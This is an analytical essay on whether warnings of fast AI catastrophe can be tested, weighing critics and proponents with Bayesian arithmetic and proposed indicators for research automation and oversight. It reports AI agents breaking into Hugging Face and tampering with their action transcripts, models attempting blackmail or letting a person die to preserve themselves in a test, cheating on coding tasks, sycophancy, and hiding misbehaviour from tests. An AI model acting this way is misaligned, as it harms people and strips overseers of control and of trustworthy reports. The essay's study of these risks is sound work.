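The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the best-known version of the objection in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), where he called the fear that AI will kill everyone "non-scientific". He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were entering a danger zone. The main answer he had heard was that he could not prove it wouldn't happen. He pressed the point because some people were calling for bans on AI development, and even for air strikes on data centres, and he thought such extreme measures needed a better basis than a danger nobody could rule out.

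In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, made a more precise complaint, directed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. Several people there seemed to put the chance of human extinction this century above 80 per cent unless the world paused AI development. Barnett argued that anyone who understands AI well enough to be so confident of extinction should also be able to make some unusual predictions about the years before it. He thought MIRI had made hardly any, so he relied on the general record of technology, which suggested to him that disaster was unlikely.

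This is a smaller demand than Andreessen's seems to be. Barnett and colleagues repeated it in their 2025 essay. They want predictions about earlier, weaker systems, and call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable", but they say it would be unreasonable to ask for an existing unfriendly superintelligence as proof. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response that still takes the danger seriously, accepts the demand for predictions.

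Yudkowsky has answered that an end point can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict the minute in which it will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is 1 in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion. Physicists can be this confident because they have observed vast numbers of such atoms decay. Barnett replied that nobody has comparable grounds for expecting AI development to end in one particular state. Someone who knows an end point can also usually say something about the path to it. An astronomer who is sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, can say where in the sky it will be next week. Yudkowsky's answer shows that confident predictions about an end point are possible, but it does not give grounds for confidence in his prediction about AI.

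Other people who warn of fast onset have said what would change their minds. Reliable estimates of r, the returns to research effort, well below 1 would count heavily against Chan and colleagues' argument for a software-driven intelligence explosion. *AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's scenario of a very fast transition. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K.'s point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong, quotes the project as saying that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reason in English that mostly reflects their actual thinking, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". People could check both before any disaster, although with varying difficulty.

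### Falsifiable compared with what?

Andreessen's questions also apply to his own promise that AI will not destroy the world and may save it. He reasons that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. If he means that AI agents will not pursue aims that nobody gave them, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are evidence against him. If he means that AI has no inner wants whatever it does, no behaviour could count against the claim, but the claim also offers no reassurance, because a system without inner wants can still break into computers.

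Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has generalised this reply. He argues that a theory is falsifiable only relative to a rival. Suppose someone warns that a fire in a room will grow and eventually kill the dog inside. If the rival view is that the fire will go out, anyone can check within minutes which is right. But if the rival view is that the fire will grow and somehow spare the dog, the two views predict the same things until the end. Kokotajlo says the people who warned about AI did make risky predictions relative to the many who thought that general AI would not arrive in their lifetimes, or that it would remain a passive tool. He says the sceptics then adopted a view that differed from the warnings only about the ending, and complained that the ending was untestable.

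That is a fair account of how some of the argument went. But few of the predictions that came true were about danger. The account therefore credits the people who warned about AI only for expecting powerful AI, and optimists who expected it too deserve the same credit.

Kokotajlo's critics answer that some theories are unfalsifiable regardless of which rival theories they are compared with. Looking up is enough to refute a theory that implies a green sky, but no observation of the sky's colour can refute a theory that allows any colour. Kokotajlo replies that even a very accommodating theory can gradually become less credible, because each day that passes without a prophesied event is slight evidence against the prophecy.

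Suppose a vague theory gives a blue sky a probability of 50 per cent and a bold one gives it 99 per cent. Seeing a blue sky shifts the odds between them by a factor of about two in favour of the bold theory (0.99 ÷ 0.5). A vague theory therefore becomes less probable relative to a rival whenever the rival makes a bolder prediction that turns out to be right. If both theories are equally vague, seeing a blue sky favours neither. So Kokotajlo is right that a test needs at least two theories, and his critics are right that a theory that allows everything can gain support only when its rivals' predictions fail.

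The comparison with a rival is also a limited defence, because "it will be safe" and "it will be dangerous" can be equally hard to test without being equally likely. Barnett bases his low estimate on the record of earlier technologies, few of which have threatened human survival. Someone who disagrees has to argue that AI differs from them in a relevant way, and the five premises are an attempt to do this. The burden of proof also depends on how strong the claim is. Barnett agrees that superintelligence could be dangerous and that people should build it cautiously, but he thinks the figure of 80 per cent needs a record of successful predictions.

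### Explaining everything afterwards

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to the evidence after the fact. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about AI for many years before language models appeared, but did not foresee these models or how easy it would be to make systems with today's command of language behave in a friendly way. When this happened, the two said that their theory had been compatible with it all along. Barnett and colleagues allow that the two may be reinterpreting their old claims, or that the claims were always vague enough to fit anything, but consider the theory unfalsifiable in either case.

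Yudkowsky and Soares discount a model's friendliness because companies train models on human writing and then train them again to be agreeable. In their view, a model that says it wants to help has only learned to say so, and many different aims could lead a system to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same argument applies to anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous, or may be planning to poison everyone. Without specific evidence of a plot, nobody takes the second possibility seriously.

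The cookie example illustrates well why suspicion needs a reason. But we trust the colleague mainly because millions of colleagues have had the opportunity to poison an office and almost none has done so. No AI system has yet had a comparable opportunity to take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares also think they have a specific reason for suspicion, which is that training produces aims nobody can predict. So the example takes us back to the dispute over whether training resembles evolution, which a rule about falsifiability cannot settle.

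S.K. defends the discount in a different way. No current model could survive without people or defeat them, so a model that aimed to would gain nothing by trying. We should therefore expect safe and dangerous systems alike to behave peacefully. This argument is coherent, but if a misaligned AI behaves exactly like an aligned one until it is strong enough to win, then bad behaviour by today's weak systems does not support the theory either.

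Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless claim such support. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to their book, lists cases that they say are just what a theory of "alien drives" predicts and the opposite of what one would expect if friendly AI were easy to make. The list includes Claude models attempting blackmail or cheating on programming tasks, xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", a version of ChatGPT flattering its users excessively, and chatbots feeding people's delusions.

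Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are all very human, so the list better supports a theory of human drives. They add that the behaviours are rare. S.K. replies that some behaviour really is strange, such as the fascination with spirals that GPT-4o and some Claude models showed, and that human drives are not reassuring given what the Nazis did. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay also thinks even a superintelligent human would be dangerous, simply because that person would want different things from everyone else.

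For falsifiability, whether the drives are alien or human matters less than whether the behaviour would have surprised someone without the theory. When a modern model cheats on a programming task, it confirms what most specialists already expected. Another commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay points to a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius and kept collecting the reward. In 2004, a Lego robot that was supposed to follow a track learned to earn just as much reward by driving along a straight section and reversing back over it. Researchers had seen reward hacking before Yudkowsky wrote about making AI friendly.

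The blackmail is better evidence, since someone who thought friendly AI was easy to make is unlikely to have predicted it. But its weight depends on how researchers obtained it. In one listed case, several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic designed for a test. This is evidence of what models can do under pressure, but weak evidence of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

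Critics also object that the predicted dates keep moving. Internet of Bugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, complains that however wrong the forecasters behind *AI 2027* turn out to be, they just move the timeline and insist they are still right. The forecasters say they already expected a later date than 2027 when they published, and have since moved it slightly later. Revising a date when progress is slower than expected is good forecasting, but it becomes evasive if the forecaster never gives more weight to the views of people who expected slow progress. These dates concern how soon digital general intelligence will arrive, not how fast harm will follow.

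Popper proposed that people agree in advance which observations would refute a theory, so that it can't be made to fit any result afterwards. He asked psychoanalysts what response from a patient would make them give up psychoanalysis itself rather than just one diagnosis. One could likewise ask Yudkowsky and Soares what behaviour in a weaker AI would make them abandon their theory of how training shapes aims. A similar question applies to Mechanize's founders, who expect developers to find and fix faults as they appear. A serious fault that survived repeated attempts to fix it, and got worse as models became more capable, ought to count against that view.

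### What years of friendly behaviour are worth

A small calculation makes it clearer what the two sides disagree about. Suppose there are only two possibilities: AI will remain safe as it becomes more capable, or it will be dangerous later. Someone starts by giving "dangerous later" a probability of 20 per cent, and then sees several years of friendly behaviour. If AI is safe, the probability of seeing this is 0.99. Call the probability of seeing it if AI is dangerous later p. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that AI is dangerous later is:

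0.2 × p ÷ (0.2 × p + 0.8 × 0.99)

If p is 0.9, this comes to 0.18 ÷ 0.972, or about 18.5 per cent. If p is 0.3, it comes to 0.06 ÷ 0.852, or about 7 per cent. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the observation is under one hypothesis as under the other. The table also shows the result if the person saw serious misbehaviour instead.

| Probability of friendly years if AI is dangerous later (p) | Likelihood ratio, dangerous to safe | Belief in "dangerous later" after friendly years | Belief after serious misbehaviour |
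|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 18.5% | 71% |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 7% | 95% |

Two people can therefore agree on the starting point, the evidence and the arithmetic, and still disagree about whether the evidence matters. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* in effect argues for a low p. The classic account of the danger is that training a system hard on an imperfect measure of success makes it value things that people don't. Companies have kept training their models harder, yet the models have become better at doing what their developers intend. S.K.'s argument that weak systems have nothing to gain from rebellion implies a high p.

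The only fair way to settle p is to look at what people expected before they saw the evidence, and the record is mixed. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) described an AI that cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong, so the idea that early friendliness proves little is older than today's chatbots. But other early warnings compared AI to a genie that grants wishes literally and disastrously, which would have led a reader to expect much more trouble from ordinary requests than people have had. Bostrom's scenario requires an AI that understands its own weakness and can plan around it. The first chatbots almost certainly could not do this, so their friendliness was probably not a strategy, but it is still weak evidence about what more capable systems will do.

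The second row of the table partly vindicates Yudkowsky and Soares. With p at 0.9, friendly years lower the estimate by only 1.5 percentage points, whereas serious misbehaviour raises it by 51. It can therefore be consistent to treat good behaviour as weak evidence and bad behaviour as strong evidence. But it isn't consistent to treat good behaviour as no evidence at all. The person expects friendly years with a probability of 97.2 per cent and misbehaviour with a probability of 2.8 per cent, and the two possible results average out to the starting estimate:

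0.972 × 18.5% + 0.028 × 71% ≈ 20%

Whatever numbers are used, if misbehaviour would raise someone's estimate of the risk, its absence must lower it. Anyone who became more worried because of the blackmail tests has implicitly accepted that finding no blackmail would have made them less worried, and to that extent their theory was falsifiable.

Misbehaviour raises the estimate so much in the table only because it has a probability of just 1 per cent under the safe hypothesis. That figure fits someone who thinks friendly AI is easy to make, but Mechanize's founders expect faults along the way. Suppose instead that serious misbehaviour in the early years has a probability of 20 per cent even if AI is safe in the long run. With p at 0.3, seeing it raises the estimate from 20 to 47 per cent, much less than before. With p at 0.9, seeing it lowers the estimate to 11 per cent. Someone who expects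 dangerous AI to hide its aims patiently should therefore find a clumsy break-in slightly reassuring, unless they can explain why a patient deceiver would be so careless.

Longer observation of friendly behaviour adds little evidence, because a system that hides its aims in one period will probably hide them in the next. If each new period were an independent test with p at 0.9, five of them would lower the estimate from 20 to about 13 per cent, but the actual reduction is probably smaller. Later periods are more informative if the systems become more capable or get better opportunities to do harm, because friendliness is then harder to explain as a lack of opportunity.

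### Replacing a refuted route

Bostrom's book describes many ways in which AI might surpass people and many ways in which that could end badly. Some readers complain that this makes his case impossible to refute, because whenever someone rules out one route to disaster, another remains. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* similarly complains that someone estimating the danger can change the cause of disaster from deceptive AI to competition for resources and raise the estimate from 5 to 7.5 per cent, and no observation would show that the new estimate is wrong.

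An argument that a technology is dangerous isn't flawed just because it describes many routes to disaster. An aeroplane can crash for many reasons, and an engineer who fixes one defect and then looks for the next is doing her job. But she also has to take the accident record into account. If an aeroplane had made millions of safe flights, she would need very good evidence to keep calling it very dangerous. AI that is more capable than people has no record of either safe operation or accidents.

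One can still check whether a forecaster lowers the total after a route is ruled out. In the earlier example, three independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each gave a total of 27 per cent. If evidence rules one out, the total should fall to 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. Someone who still says 27 per cent has to explain the other eight points. A newly discovered route might account for them, but a careful forecaster would already have set aside some probability for routes nobody had thought of, so such a discovery should on average leave the total unchanged.

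In 2008, Yudkowsky predicted that a single AI would suddenly leap ahead, and he gave little weight to neural networks or sheer computing power. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that several competing companies have improved over years, using enormous amounts of hardware. A sudden leap could still come, but AI has so far developed very differently from how he expected, and he is if anything more certain of disaster than before. He may have other reasons, such as slow progress in making AI safe. If so, his confidence should rest on those reasons, and the route he originally predicted should no longer add to it.

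People who warn about AI often give incompatible accounts of how the disaster would happen, which raises a similar problem. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* takes this as a reason to be wary of high probabilities, but not as a sign that the risk is small, since the field is young and has no agreed theory. That seems right, because if five people are each nearly certain of a different mechanism, at least four are overconfident.

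The objection is weaker against fast-onset risk than against AI catastrophe in general, because the fast routes (engineered viruses, escaped systems and seizures of power) all require that people cannot respond in time. Good evidence that people could respond in time would weaken the case for all of them.

### Probabilities with nothing to check them against

In 1662, the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone who doubted him could check the same records. The Cosmos Institute contrasts his figure with "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky's is at least 95 per cent, Geoffrey Hinton's is between 10 and 20 per cent, and Andreessen's is zero. The average among surveyed AI researchers is about 14 per cent. If cardiologists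 disagreed this much about a patient after seeing the same scans, we would doubt their competence.

The essay gives three main arguments that such numbers describe only the speaker's state of mind. First, an objective probability needs a reference class, meaning a set of similar events in which one can count how often something happened, and human extinction has none. One could class extinction by AI as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and each choice suggests a different number. Second, the judgment of good forecasters cannot replace a reference class, because they earned their reputations on questions with short horizons and plenty of precedents. Third, no outcome could show that an estimate of 30 per cent was wrong. If humanity survives, the forecaster can say that the estimate gave survival a 70 per cent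 chance. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy.

The arguments about reference classes and forecasters are strong. The argument about outcomes would also count against weather forecasts, since a single dry day doesn't refute a 30 per cent chance of rain. We judge weather forecasts by looking at many of them together. Extinction offers no such series of cases, so the problem with outcomes is the reference-class problem again.

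The Cosmos Institute goes too far in saying that no observation or outcome could decide between risk estimates of 95 per cent and 50 per cent. Suppose that people build superintelligence and live safely alongside it for a century. The first forecaster gave this a 5 per cent chance and the second gave it 50 per cent, so the outcome favours the second by ten to one. A catastrophe would favour the first by less than two to one (0.95 ÷ 0.5), and might leave nobody alive to compare the forecasts. More confident forecasts of catastrophe are therefore easier to refute, but the refutation would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build superintelligence.

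A bet might settle the matter earlier. The essay points out that bookmakers and insurers lose money when they misjudge the odds, but there is no market in which people lose money for a bad estimate of P(doom). In the comments on Barnett and colleagues' essay, two people discussed a bet that would solve part of this problem. One of them expected AI to bring either disaster or vast abundance, perhaps by about 2035, and money would be useless to him after either. He would therefore receive $1,000 immediately and, if the world was still normal at the end of 2034, repay $2,000, scaled up by the growth of the stock market.

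The other person put the chance of not being repaid, for reasons unrelated to AI, at about 25 per cent, and the chance of human extinction this century at much less than 1 per cent. The terms he would accept therefore depended mostly on how far he trusted a stranger. Bets like this can reveal large differences of opinion about whether AI will soon transform the world, but they cannot measure a small risk of extinction or distinguish catastrophe from abundance.

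Estimates of the risk can be checked against evidence before any catastrophe if forecasters say what would change them. An estimate of 30 per cent is hard to criticise on its own. If a forecaster adds that they would say 15 per cent if AI systems given real opportunities to escape control did not take them, others can hold them to that. The Cosmos Institute recommends something similar. It wants researchers to test specific conjectures, such as that a certain kind of training will produce deceptive behaviour, and it says explicitly that AI risk deserves attention. But its essay also points out that researchers who find an AI system deceiving people in a laboratory still have no tested model for turning that finding into a probability of extinction. Epidemiologists had such models for COVID-19 and could compare their output with the number of deaths.

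### Where the objections succeed

These criticisms apply most strongly to Yudkowsky and Soares. Lawfare's review of their book calls its central thesis unproven because it depends on three questions that they may be unable to settle: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. To be nearly certain about all three, they would need a theory with a record of risky predictions, and they don't have one. Barnett and colleagues are also right that much of the evidence in the book's supplement fits other theories equally well. These criticisms count against Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence, but they don't refute the weaker claim that training might produce dangerous aims.

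Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is not a sound objection to Chan and colleagues, whose argument depends on quantities that researchers are already trying to measure. *AI 2027* also answers it by naming an observation that would justify more optimism, as did Vinge, who in 1993 gave dates and described what the world would look like if he was wrong. The complaint about shifting routes applies more to Yudkowsky than to the others, because he has remained confident even though much of his original story failed.

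The critique of probabilities succeeds against anyone who presents a single figure as if it were a measurement, including Yudkowsky with his 95 per cent and Andreessen with his more extreme zero. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can change a probability of exactly zero, so Andreessen's estimate is the only one in the debate that is strictly unfalsifiable for the person who holds it.

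## Which parts of the claim can be tested in advance

Nobody can test the whole argument for fast-onset risk in advance, because a full test would require the disaster to happen. But some of the five premises can be tested separately. AI companies can measure, as the change happens, how much of their research AI does. It is much harder to find out whether people would react to a catastrophe in time, because the only evidence comes from smaller incidents.

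### Why the full test is out of reach

Even indirect evidence can be dangerous to collect. In *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson point out that learning how very powerful AI behaves usually means building more powerful AI, which increases the risk if the risk is real. They therefore think researchers should also look for theoretical evidence.

A long record without a disaster would also prove less than it seems to. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom explained why, with dangers such as asteroid impacts in mind. Nobody is left to record an event that kills everyone, so survivors see too few such events in their past. Suppose an event has a probability P of happening in some period, and a probability Q of killing everyone if it happens. People survive with a probability of 1 − PQ, and they survive having seen the event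 with a probability of P(1 − Q). Among survivors, the share who find the event in their records is:

P(1 − Q) ÷ (1 − PQ)

Suppose the chance of an event (P) is 50 per cent, and the chance that it kills everyone if it happens (Q) is 90 per cent. The chance that survivors have the event in their past is then 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 per cent. Survivors who took their own history as a fair sample would think the event about a fifth as likely as it is. If the event always killed everyone, no survivors would have it in their past, however high P was.

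Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning goes, because survival may itself be evidence. If an always fatal event had a 50 per cent chance of happening, people had a 50 per cent chance of surviving, but if there was no danger, they were certain to survive. Someone who counts their own survival as evidence should therefore double the odds that there was no danger, while someone who takes survival for granted should leave the odds unchanged.

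For AI, the problem is mostly in the future, because AI more capable than people has no track record yet. The problem also affects only harms that leave no witnesses. A fast-onset catastrophe could leave most of humanity alive, and smaller disasters would leave a record, so their absence would be evidence of safety.

Tests of AI behaviour have a different weakness, because a system may recognise that it is being tested. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour, researchers may struggle to tell whether safety is improving. There is already some evidence of hiding. According to Chan and colleagues, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions.

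Suppose a system breaks the rules in one of every hundred opportunities it takes to be real, but never when it recognises a test. If it never recognises tests, its chance of passing 1,000 of them without an incident is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it could fail only the other 100, and its chance of passing them all is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. A thousand clean results therefore almost rule out such a system in the first case but are only weak evidence against it in the second, and the testers may not know which case applies.

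### What a useful model would need

If experiments are dangerous or unreliable, mathematics might help. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson asked what a mathematical model would have to contain before we could learn anything from it about extinction from misaligned AI. They explain their method with a story about a rocket.

Alice has built a rocket that she expects to land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss because it points at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. An accurate model might need calculus, which people in their world may not have invented. A cruder model can still settle Bob's objection, but only if it includes everything the objection depends on: the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion, and the flight time. A model with a stationary Moon would show the rocket landing, but it wouldn't address Bob's objection. Even a model that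 includes all three can fail, for instance if it leaves out the Moon's size.

Kovarik and colleagues apply this method to a hypothesis they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) The hypothesis is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. The usual argument for it is that people will specify the goal imperfectly, that a powerful system can use almost anything in the world as a resource, that humans depend on the world staying roughly as it is, and that such a system would get round any restrictions. A model that can test this argument has to meet several conditions:

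- Its designers have at least tried to make it resemble the thing they are studying. The rules of chess are a good model of the game, but not of a war between two medieval kingdoms.
- The things people care about, such as humans and happiness, consist of simpler parts. A model in which the AI chooses between two actions labelled "help" and "harm" fails this condition.
- The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything. Gather Town, a virtual space for online conferences, has many parts, but they are inert.
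- Some outcome represents human extinction.
- The AI has at least one way round its restrictions. For example, it can act through other agents, copy itself, interfere with restrictions that are part of the model's world, or exploit something its designer did not know about.

A rigorous proof also requires that a team of outstanding experts can find a strategy for each goal and prove that it is close to the best. They can do this for simple decision problems and some variants of poker, but those models don't include people made of parts or anything else that could be dismantled. The real world meets all the other conditions, but nobody can solve it. Each condition seems to make a model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be far too complex to solve. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger might be invisible to current scientific methods whether or not it is real.

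That conclusion is a conjecture and does not prove that no suitable model exists. Researchers can also run experiments on models that are too complex to solve. Even a proof of the hypothesis would not establish fast-onset risk, because the hypothesis concerns unlimited optimisation and does not specify how capable an AI must be to become dangerous. The conditions also apply to models in which AI turns out to be harmless. A simple simulation that the AI cannot take apart does not test the argument for danger.

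### Measuring part of a curve

Premise 2, that automated research would greatly speed up AI progress, seems easier to test because researchers can measure how fast AI improves. But Ord shows that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards infinity unless researchers assume a particular form of growth.

Suppose researchers find that making AI 1 per cent more capable raises the amount it improves each month by 1.2 per cent. This figure, 1.2, is an elasticity. In the standard equation the elasticity never changes, and any value above 1 leads to infinite capability by some fixed date. Ord gives an equation that behaves differently:

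dA/dt = A · log(A)

In Ord's equation, the elasticity is 1 + 1/log(A), with natural logarithms. When log(A) is 5, the elasticity is 1.2, so a measurement at that point could not distinguish this equation from one with a constant elasticity of 1.2. But in Ord's equation the elasticity falls towards 1 as A rises, and capability grows faster than exponentially but remains finite on every date. Elasticity could also start above 1 and later drop below it, which would slow progress, or start below 1 and rise. Ord concludes that an elasticity above 1 is limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is limited evidence against it. Imprecise measurements make prediction even harder when the true value is close to 1.

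The choice of measure can also create a false alarm. An AI that gets 99 per cent of its tasks right completes about 100 for each failure, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right completes about 1,000. A graph of tasks per failure would therefore rise towards infinity as an AI approached perfect reliability, even if it did only one kind of work. Ord thinks METR's measure, the length of the tasks AI can complete, has this problem to some extent.

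However, policymakers do not need to know whether capability would ever become infinite. Ord imagines growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months. If that pattern continued, capability would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would never become infinite, but it would grow more than 1,300-fold in the first year. Measurements of the recent trend are more useful for predicting the next few months than for predicting the eventual outcome, and the next few months may matter most for premise 5. Ord also suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, meaning how long each round of improvement takes.

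### Tests for each premise

The table lists observations that would count for or against each premise, and where the evidence stood in late 2026.

| Premise | What would count for it | What would count against it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People will build AI that can do expert AI research | AI completes research projects that take experts months, including the choice of what to study | For years, AI makes no headway on some essential part of research, such as difficult debugging | Well supported and getting stronger, though AI still fails some debugging tasks that experts can do |
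| 2. Using it will greatly speed up AI progress | Software improves faster as AI does more of the research, without faster growth in compute | AI does nearly all the research for a year and progress is no faster | Unsettled. Progress has sped up, but nobody has shown how much of this is due to AI's own work |
| 3. The resulting systems could cause an irreversible catastrophe | In safe tests, AI manages every difficult step of a dangerous project | AI keeps getting better but still depends on scarce materials or skilled human help | Partly supported. AI is a strong hacker, but nobody can safely test the final steps |
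| 4. Some of them would do so | More capable models break rules more often, in realistic situations they do not recognise as tests | Capable models pass up real opportunities to escape or seize resources, and researchers can explain why | Supported for lesser harms by the break-in at Hugging Face. No direct evidence about catastrophic ones |
| 5. People could not respond in time | Incidents take longer to discover, or spread further, as AI improves | Companies find and stop escaped systems within hours, including in unannounced drills | Mixed. People discovered the break-in, but existing reporting rules barely cover AI that companies use internally |

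The test of premise 2 needs precise terms, or either side could explain away the result. For example, both sides could agree that the premise has failed if AI does at least 95 per cent of the research work at a leading company for a full year, compute grows no faster than before, and software efficiency still improves at its old rate. A year leaves time for several three-month training runs. The company would also have to run as many digital researchers as its hardware allows, because nobody would expect faster progress if AI only did the same amount of work as the staff it replaced. If premise 2 failed this test, the result would contradict Davidson and Houlden's assumption, in their simulation, that full automation would make software progress at least twice as fast, even before any feedback.

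This test becomes possible only once AI does nearly all the research, which is also when an intelligence explosion could begin. But partial automation provides earlier evidence. The work left to people limits the gain, so research can become at most twice as fast when AI does half of it, and 20 times as fast when AI does 95 per cent. If AI's share rose from half to 95 per cent and progress hardly sped up, something other than the work left to people would be limiting it. Rapid gains along the way would support premise 2 well before full automation.

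The available tests for premises 3 and 4 stop short of the harm itself. A test can show that an AI has the knowledge to make a pathogen more dangerous, but nobody will let it make and release one. Laboratories can offer a model a fake opportunity to seize power, but the model may detect that it is fake. Premise 5 may be the most neglected, since companies could already test it by holding unannounced drills and publishing how long their staff took to notice a simulated escape. Success would be good evidence about present systems, but weaker evidence about systems that improve ten times as fast.

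### Experiments on the pace of research

The estimates of r, the returns to research effort, come from historical records in which staff, compute and data all grew together. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that researchers have already learned most of what they can from such records and would now learn more from experiments. They propose three kinds of experiment.

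One test would measure how much software progress comes from better data. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, then compare the four combinations. If most of the improvement came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software-driven intelligence explosion less likely.

Another test would give research teams different amounts of compute at random and see how much each team discovers. Random allocation matters because companies normally give more hardware to their best people and most promising projects, which makes hardware look more productive than it is. If teams with a tenth of the compute made nearly as many discoveries, a large AI workforce could make rapid progress on a fixed stock of hardware. If discoveries fell in proportion to compute, extra researchers would mostly be waiting for compute.

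In the third test, researchers would find improvements in small training runs and check whether they still work in large ones. The more reliably they do, the less compute a digital workforce would need. Josephson and his colleagues have run small-scale tests of this kind, and the results are some evidence against the expectation that research will need little compute.

All three experiments have practical limits. Only a company that can afford one of the largest training runs can check whether a discovery works at that size, and such companies have little reason to spend the money on a question of public interest. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum also doubted that these were the right experiments. He suggested studying what keeps AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data or its inability to keep learning on the job. That would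 test premise 1, while Ho and Whitfill's experiments mainly test premise 2, so neither approach replaces the other.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper tests. Teams of AI agents could replace the human teams, which would allow many repetitions under identical conditions. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If they expected little from more researchers alone but a lot from more compute alone, that would suggest compute is the bottleneck, although managers have no experience of a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

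Companies already have some of the missing evidence, so obtaining it would not require an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI to do research, as opposed to testing ideas or paying staff. Without these figures, outsiders cannot work out how quickly research effort is growing, so they cannot tell whether each unit of effort produces more or less than it used to.

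### Indicators of automation

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators that companies, governments and outside organisations could track. Some show how much of the research AI does. As that share grows, companies will probably spend more of their research budgets on hardware rather than salaries, and use more of their compute to run AI systems that do research. They may also employ fewer human researchers. Outsiders can already estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources. Records of how researchers spend their time would be more informative but take more work to collect.

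Other indicators concern what Chan, Padarath and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than the remaining staff can check. It could also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs of their work and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. The gap is a good test of premise 5 because it is not obvious in advance whether automation will widen or narrow it. Companies could record which important decisions they leave to AI, what their AI systems have permission to do, and how often a system tries to subvert their controls. They could also re-examine old work to see how many errors their reviewers missed.

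No single indicator is enough. An increase in the number of important decisions made by AI might just mean that AI has become more reliable, but it would be much more worrying if reviewers were also finding more defects in AI's work. For the same reason, Chan, Padarath and colleagues want companies to use tests and staff surveys to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up everything else. They suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up because success is harder to measure.

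Companies may not want to publish some of this. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. That would protect trade secrets, but the public could not check whether officials had drawn the right conclusions.

### How the forecasts have done

Forecasts provide another test if forecasters commit to them in advance. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), reported that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

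| Prediction | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date by which a leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The forecast in the first row was far off. The best score was 72 per cent when the scenario came out, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The last row matters more for fast-onset risk, because a small lead makes it harder for one company to gain power that nobody else can match.

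Averaging by category gives an overall grade of 58 to 66 per cent, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. The forecasters prefer the lower figures because 7 of the 15 individual predictions concerned compute. They also found an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown on the faulty graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of their model that matched the scenario's dates.

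These predictions mostly test whether powerful AI will arrive soon, not whether its effects will be fast. The main exception is how much AI speeds up AI research, where progress was behind the forecast. The forecasters had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when they started. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of them explained that the low grade was mainly due to this revision rather than to slow growth since then. Forecasters can't tell how much progress there has been without reliable measurements of the starting point. A clearer test will come at the end of 2026, by which time *AI 2027* predicts that AI will be making software research 1.9 times as fast.

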